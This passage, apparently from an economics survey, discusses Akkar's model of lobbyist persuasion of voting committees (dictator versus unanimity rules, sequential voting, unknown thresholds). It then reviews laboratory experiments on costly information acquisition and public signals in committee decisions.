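The three voters are equally demanding, so choosing another dictator would only change who bears the losses. Unanimity is at least as good for everyone as any dictatorship and better for at least one voter. When the members agree on which policies are good, a demanding dictator who protects her own interests also protects her colleagues'. If she cares only about her own industry, her colleagues need vetoes to protect themselves.

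Members can differ in milder ways without undermining the case for a dictator, but it may be harder to tell which member she should be. In the earlier example of a good, useless or harmful medicine, the doctor and the budget officer would agree if they knew the truth, but they dislike the two kinds of failure to different degrees. If neither can investigate, the more demanding member is the one whom the firm can persuade to approve fewer medicines than the other would, and letting her decide alone gives the same result as requiring unanimity.

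Which member is the most demanding depends on the prior. Suppose 20 percent of medicines are good. If 5 percent are useless, the doctor would approve 28 percent of all medicines and the budget officer 31 percent, so the doctor should decide. If 30 percent are useless, the doctor would approve 51 percent and the budget officer 33 percent, so the budget officer should decide. Akkar's model has only good and bad policies, so the same member is the most demanding at every prior, and a statute can permanently give her the decision.

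### Private messages and research into colleagues' findings

Akkar assumes that the lobbyist shows everyone the same evidence and that members' investigations are independent conditional on the truth, but argues that the results hold without either restriction.

Private messages don't help the lobbyist when one member decides, because only what that member learns matters. Under other rules they can help a great deal, as in the example of the board that approved 94 percent of medicines. The lobbyist can still send every member the same result, so it never does worse than with the trial designed for the most demanding member. It switches to private messages only if they win more approvals. That trial already gets every good policy enacted, so the additional approvals must be of bad policies.

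A similar argument applies to members' research. Suppose a member could find out what her colleagues had learned, perhaps by asking their assistants. In the equilibrium behind the theorem, her colleagues do no research at b*, so they know only the public result and she would learn nothing new.

This defence covers only the lobbyist-preferred equilibrium. In the equilibrium where both members of the two-member board look for proof, each has a strong incentive to learn what the other has found. Denti, in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, studies this incentive in other games and finds that severe coordination problems can arise when learning takes effort and players can learn only about the state of the world, not about each other's information. If members could investigate each other's findings, the equilibria might differ from those described above.

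### Voting one after another

Akkar considers only rules under which members vote at the same time and leaves sequential voting to future research. Gershkov and Szentes found that the best mechanism without a lobbyist is sequential. *Approval voting with costly information* finds that when voters must pay to learn their own preferences, sequential voting does better than simultaneous voting in some cases and worse in others.

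When a lobbyist is involved, letting a member see an earlier vote can make her harder to persuade. The toxicologist B and her strict colleague A both had to approve. When they voted at the same time, A voted yes without doing any research, so the firm could publish nothing and rely on B's check. If A sees B vote yes first, A investigates before voting, because B's check alone doesn't convince her.

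When members vote openly in the right order, the firm wins approval only 40 percent of the time by staying silent. It does better by running the trial that raises everyone's belief to 0.925, which wins approval 43.2 percent of the time, the same as if A decided alone. The firm therefore loses the advantage it had under unanimity.

If members treat an unexpected no vote as a mistake, the main step of Akkar's proof seems to carry over to sequential voting, so no sequential rule would beat the dictatorship. At b*, every remaining member then still wants the policy enacted, and research is worth no more to her than it would be if she decided alone. The lobbyist can therefore still win approval with probability p/b*.

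The step fails if members take an unexpected no vote as a sign that a colleague has found something wrong. They might then investigate, and the member who voted no would benefit without investigating herself. As with simultaneous voting, the result depends on which equilibrium members play.

### Thresholds the lobbyist does not know

In Akkar's model, the lobbyist knows exactly how much evidence each member needs. Suppose the strict member decides alone and the lobbyist isn't sure how easily she can do research. Her κ is either 2.5, which gives her a persuasion threshold of 0.925, or 10, which gives her a threshold of 0.831.

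If the firm raises her belief to 0.925, it wins approval 43.2 percent of the time, whether her research is cheap or expensive. If it runs a weaker trial that raises her belief only to 0.831, it wins approval 48.1 percent of the time when her research is expensive, but only 30.1 percent of the time when it is cheap, because she then investigates. The firm prefers the weaker trial if it puts the chance that her research is cheap below 27 percent.

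| Firm raises her belief to 0.831 | Her research is expensive | Her research is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Does she investigate after a pass? | No | Yes |
| Good medicines approved | 100% | 70% |
| Bad medicines approved | 13.5% | 3.8% |

When the firm guesses wrong, the dictator does costly research and blocks three in ten good medicines. When the firm knew her threshold, she never did research or blocked a good medicine, and the proof that her dictatorship is dominant relied on both facts. Her expected payoff falls from 0.068 to 0.029, so she would like the firm to know how good she is at research. Telling the firm wouldn't work, because a member whose research was expensive would also claim to be good at it to get stronger evidence.

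*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a related problem with one decision-maker whose preferences the lobbyist doesn't know. The decision-maker must also make an effort to take in the lobbyist's evidence, so a trial has to be worth her attention as well as favourable. In Dall'Ara's applications, the lobbyist does best by withholding detail about favourable states. *The comparative statics of persuasion* covers committees whose voters have hidden thresholds, but those voters do no research of their own.

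The designer may be uncertain too. Naming the wrong dictator on the three-member board would raise the share of bad medicines approved from 5.4 percent to 20 percent or more. Requiring unanimity is a reasonable precaution because it gives the most demanding member a veto, whoever she is, but the toxicologist example shows that unanimity can work less well than choosing the right dictator.

### When no lobbyist appears

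The theorem justifies ignoring every member except the dictator only when the lobbyist supplies the evidence. Without a lobbyist, the other members' research has value, and the best voting rule depends on the cost and accuracy of that research, as in Persico's work.

Suppose two strict members with κ = 2.5 consider a medicine that is good with probability 0.8, and no firm is involved. If one member decides alone, she investigates and has an expected payoff of 0.039, net of her research cost, while her colleague does nothing and expects 0.078. If either can approve the medicine, there is an equilibrium in which both investigate and each expects 0.065. Their average payoff rises from 0.059 to 0.065 because the benefit of the second member's research exceeds its cost. The share of bad medicines approved falls from 19 to 10 percent, while the share of good ones approved falls only from 58 to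 55 percent.

A single decision-maker can also be best without a lobbyist, but for a different reason. *Do we need a (large) committee?* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2025) finds that a small committee, often just one person, is best if the cost of information meets a standard condition or the population is large enough. A larger committee may be best if a little information costs almost nothing but a lot is expensive. In Akkar's model, the shape of the cost function affects only who the dictator should be.

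A statute may have to cover medicines with and without a firm behind them. On the three-member board with a prior of 0.4, the lenient and middle members want the strict member in charge when there is a firm and the lenient member in charge when there isn't. If the board must choose between these two dictators in advance, the lenient member prefers the strict one if a firm appears in at least about 15 percent of cases, and the middle member does if a firm appears in at least about 23 percent.

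## Laboratory experiments on free and costly information in committees

Akkar's theorem assumes that members stop investigating once the public evidence is strong enough, and that they see less point in research when their votes seldom matter. Economists have tested both ideas on students, who typically earn money by guessing which of two jars a computer has picked. None of the experiments below combines a lobbyist who designs the evidence, members who pay for their own research, and a comparison of voting rules, as Akkar's model does. Where subjects received free public evidence, the experimenter fixed its accuracy, and nobody stood to gain from misleading them.

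### Buying signals under majority rule

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, tested for free-riding among 368 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in groups of three, seven or thirteen. In each of 25 rounds, a group faced a red or a blue jar with equal probability. Each member could pay to draw a ball and see its colour privately. In most sessions 70 percent of the balls matched the jar's colour, and in the rest all of them did. Everyone then had to vote, and if the majority named the right colour, each member earned 100 points, worth one dollar.

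A ball that is right 70 percent of the time is worth 20 points to somebody guessing alone, because it raises her chance of being right from 50 to 70 percent. In a group of three where the other two buy, her vote decides the outcome 42 percent of the time, so the ball is worth 8.4 points. In a group of seven where nobody else buys, the other six votes are guesses that split evenly 31 percent of the time, so the ball is worth about 6.3 points. It is worth less if the others buy. At a price of 8 points, the theory therefore predicts that everyone in a group of three buys and nobody in a group of seven does.

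| Ball's accuracy | Group size | Price | Predicted to buy | Bought | Group predicted to be right | Group was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 70% | 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 70% | 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
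| 100% | 7 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

With perfectly reliable balls, subjects behaved much as the theory predicts, and members of larger groups left more of the buying to others. With less reliable balls, buying did not collapse as predicted. At a price of 8, it fell only from 58 to 51 to 46 percent as groups grew, and these differences were not statistically significant.

Larger groups therefore did better, although the theory predicts that they would do worse. After the cost of the balls, the average member earned about 60 points in a group of three, 67 in a group of seven and 72 in a group of thirteen. The predicted figures are 70, 50 and 50.

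Some subjects may have treated the problem as if they were guessing alone, which would make a ball worth buying at any price up to 20. This would explain why so many bought in groups of seven and thirteen, but not why subjects in groups of three made 30 to 42 percent fewer purchases than predicted at prices of 5 and 8. Nor would it explain why 27 percent bought at a price of 25, which is more than a ball was worth even to someone guessing alone.

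Bhattacharya and colleagues get the best fit from a model in which subjects dislike risk and make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more. With the same two parameters for every group that drew the less reliable balls, the model predicts buying rates of 54, 46 and 43 percent at a price of 8, close to the observed rates. It does worse for groups of seven at a price of 5, predicting 52 percent when the observed rate was 77 percent.

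Mistakes also show up more clearly when the theory predicts that nobody buys or that everybody buys, because every mistake then moves the purchase rate away from the prediction in the same direction. Five of the six predictions for the less reliable balls are of this kind, so part of the contrast with reliable balls may come from the choice of prices. The same applies to Akkar's prediction that no member investigates after the lobbyist's trial, since any error would be a departure from it.

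Members of these groups voted without seeing what their colleagues had bought. *The Swing Voter's Curse Revisited* (Bandyopadhyay, Deb and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how much members could see. Subjects chose between a signal that was right 90 percent of the time and a weaker one that came with extra money, and then voted by majority rule or abstained. When subjects could not see what their colleagues had learned, many of those with weak signals abstained, and their groups did worse than groups that could see more. Abstaining wasted information, since even a weak signal was better than a guess. Akkar's members also vote without seeing each other's findings.

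### When free evidence comes before the decision to buy

None of the Pittsburgh groups had any public evidence, so their purchases can't show how people respond to a convincing trial. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, gave free evidence to 72 students in Guatemala and 84 in the United States, each deciding alone. The students guessed whether a jar was one colour or another, when 60 percent of its balls matched the jar's colour, and earned 700 more experimental dollars for a right guess than for a wrong one. Everyone saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per ball that the computer drew each round from between 0 and 100 experimental dollars.

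The experimenters varied how many of the free balls subjects saw before deciding whether to buy. For the first 24 rounds, the table gives the share of decisions in which subjects bought at least one ball.

| Free balls already seen | Free balls still to come | Belief in the likelier colour | Predicted to buy | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each colour | 0 | 50% | 68% | 75% |
| One of each colour | 2 | 50% | 35% | 66% |
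| None | 4 | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 0 | 69% | 4% | 35% |
| Two of the same colour | 2 | 69% | 15% | 54% |
| Four of the same colour | 0 | 84% | 3% | 21% |

The rows with no free balls to come match the order of events in Akkar's model, where members see the lobbyist's result before deciding whether to investigate. As the free evidence became more one-sided, the share who bought fell from 75 to 35 to 21 percent. This supports the theory's main claim about a single decision-maker, that strong enough evidence discourages her from looking for more.

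After four balls of the same colour, a subject would change her guess only if she bought all five extra balls and every one was the other colour. The chance of that was about 2 percent, so buying was worthwhile only if the balls cost almost nothing. Subjects still bought extra balls in a fifth of these cases. In the lone member's problem, a lobbyist raises her belief to exactly the level at which she has no reason to investigate. If one member in five investigates anyway, the lobbyist loses some approvals at that belief and may prefer to provide stronger evidence.

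Timing matters because a little information is often useless by itself. Suppose a subject has seen three red balls and one blue one, and no more free balls are coming. Buying one or two balls can't give her a reason to switch her guess, because one more blue ball leaves red ahead and two only produce a tie. If she has instead seen two red balls and will see two more after deciding whether to buy, a single bought ball can matter. If it and the last two are all blue, blue leads three to two. Her belief is 69 percent in both cases, but expecting more free balls makes a small purchase worthwhile. Buying rose from 35 to 54 percent. Among the American students, who tried every version, the rise was smaller, from about 31 to 41 percent.

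If her evidence is evenly split, the effect reverses, and free evidence replaces bought evidence. One bought ball settles the guess when no free balls are coming, but later free balls might outweigh it.

The additional purchases did not noticeably improve the guesses. At a belief of 69 percent, subjects were right 73 percent of the time when free balls were still to come and 71 percent when they had seen them all. On a committee, however, one member's research can also help the others. Aycinena and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason courts tell jurors not to discuss a case until they have heard all the evidence. A juror who expects to learn from a later discussion has more reason to pay attention to the evidence.

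These subjects chose how many balls of fixed accuracy to buy, whereas the committee members in Akkar's model can design any test they like. The subjects also worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether people leave research to others after seeing good public evidence.

### Committees with a public expert

In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) studied committees whose members received information for free. In their experiment at the University of Edinburgh, each committee member received a private signal that was right 65 percent of the time. In some committees, all members also saw the same public signal, which was right 70 percent of the time. Committees kept the same members for 60 rounds of majority voting, and after each round the members learned the votes and the right answer.

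A member whose private signal contradicts the public one should still think the public signal is right with probability 0.56, so she would follow it if she decided alone. But a majority of fifteen private signals is right 89 percent of the time. In the best equilibrium with identical strategies, members therefore almost always vote for their private signals when these contradict the public one. In another equilibrium, everyone follows the public signal because no single vote could change the outcome.

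| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Should vote for own signal when the two disagree | 94% | 97% |
| Voted for own signal when the two disagreed | 35% | 31% |
| Decisions that matched the public signal | 98% | 100% |
| Right decisions without a public signal | 70% | 83% |
| Right decisions with a public signal | 74% | 70% |

The public signal made fifteen-member committees substantially worse. In seven-member committees, the difference was not significant, partly because members without a public signal often voted against their own evidence.

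The public signal was so influential because it was more accurate than the private signals, not simply because everyone could see it. When Kawamura and Vlaseros lowered its accuracy to 60 percent, below that of the private signals, members voted for their own signals in 82 percent of cases where the two signals disagreed. Presenting the original 70 percent as a known starting probability, rather than as a signal on the screen each round, raised votes for private signals to 60 percent, but 92 percent of decisions still matched the option favored by the starting probability.

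Many subjects also underestimated how accurate fifteen weak signals are when combined. The experimenters asked members of committees with the 70 percent public signal whether they would rather have a computer follow that signal or count all fifteen private ones. Only 40 percent chose the private signals. When their own signal disagreed with the public one, subjects who correctly answered this question and a similar one voted for their own signal 46 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the rest. But few of those who understood the benefit of pooling thought that most of their colleagues did, and a member who expects the majority to follow the public signal has no reason to vote differently.

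Akkar judges voting rules by the equilibrium the lobbyist prefers, in which members follow the public evidence. The Edinburgh committees nearly always reached the decision that the public evidence favoured, even though their members had useful, free evidence of their own. Akkar's approach therefore seems less pessimistic than it might first appear.

The experimenter chose the public signal, which was equally reliable in both directions. A lobbyist would choose a different one. In the same setting, the lobbyist could run a test that always favours its preferred option when that option is right, and also favours it 54 percent of the time when it is wrong. A favourable result would leave members' belief that the option is right at 0.65, and a contrary private signal would lower it only to 0.5, where a member is indifferent. The experiment gives no evidence on whether people would trust such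 a lopsided test or discount it because of who designed it.

### How voting rules change the demand for evidence

In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022) compared individuals with groups of three that decided by majority or unanimity. Subjects had to guess which of two jars was the right one while watching a display of each jar's probability, which became more informative over time. Each subject earned two dollars if the guess was right and paid 40 cents per minute of watching. In groups, the display stopped as soon as two members agreed on a guess under majority rule, or all three under unanimity.

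All members saw the same display and paid the same cost, so no one could free-ride. In theory, the voting rule should make no difference, and everyone should stop once one jar has an 81 percent chance of being right. This stopping point is comparable to a persuasion threshold. Readers can calculate the average belief at the deciding vote from estimates in the *Online Appendix for "Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups"* (2024).

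| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| Groups under majority rule | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Groups under unanimity | 79.9% | 83.7% |

With experience, unanimous groups stopped collecting evidence slightly after the ideal point, while majority groups stopped well before it. In the published version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that groups collecting evidence over time do better under unanimity.

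The difference would matter to a lobbyist. If a firm faced a prior of 0.4 and had to raise each group's belief to that group's average in the later rounds, the formula for a single decision-maker implies that the majority group would approve 24 percent of bad medicines and the unanimous group 13 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because no lobbyist took part and the groups gathered the evidence themselves.

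Groups under unanimity demanded more evidence because they had to wait for their most demanding member. Reshidi and colleagues found that members under this rule behaved almost exactly as individuals deciding alone did. This fits the ranking of k-majority rules, where unanimity makes the lobbyist satisfy the member with the highest persuasion threshold. Under majority rule, however, members also voted sooner than they would have alone, possibly because they wanted a say before two quick colleagues could end the round.

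Subjects also lowered their standards the longer they waited, though in theory these should stay fixed. In the later rounds, a majority group's standard fell by almost one percentage point for every five seconds of delay. In another version, subjects had to choose the watching time in advance, and individuals chose 42 seconds on average when 30 was ideal. Majority groups were more accurate when they committed to a time than when they could stop whenever two members agreed.

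This experiment compares voting rules but leaves out private research, which makes a colleague's spare vote so important in Akkar's model. *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (2020), by Elbittar, Gomberg, Martinelli and Palfrey, comes closer to the model because members could buy private signals and decided by majority or unanimity. According to Aycinena and colleagues, subjects there bought less information than the theory predicts. This may be because some of them leaned towards one answer before seeing any evidence, so a single weak signal seemed unlikely to change their minds.

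### Members who want different things

Disagreement may also affect whether a committee looks for evidence. In *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) study groups that vote on whether to obtain public information and then vote on a policy. In one of their examples, Jane gains 6 from a change if conditions are good and loses 1 if they are bad, and both are equally likely. If she decided alone without further information, she would make the change. Learning the conditions first is therefore worth 0.5 to her, because half the time it lets her avoid a loss of 1.

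Now suppose two colleagues would outvote her if the group knew nothing, but a majority would agree with her once it learned the truth. She would gain nothing without information and 6 half the time with it, so information is worth 3 to her. If the majority would make the change whatever it learned, information is worth nothing to her.

Experimenters put Colombian college students in groups with two computer players and varied the computer players' payoffs. Each subject first revealed what information was worth to her when everyone in the group wanted the same thing. She then voted on whether a group with different interests should get information at that price. When information could change a subject's own preferred policy, she was more willing to vote for it if the group disagreed beforehand, and less willing if the group would still disagree afterwards. When information could not change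 her preference, the results were inconclusive.

The members of the drug board disagree only until they know whether a medicine is good. By this logic, a member whose colleagues would outvote her should value public evidence more than she would if she decided alone. The experiment tested such choices only under majority rule. It also gave the information to the whole group, so it doesn't show how much research members would do privately.
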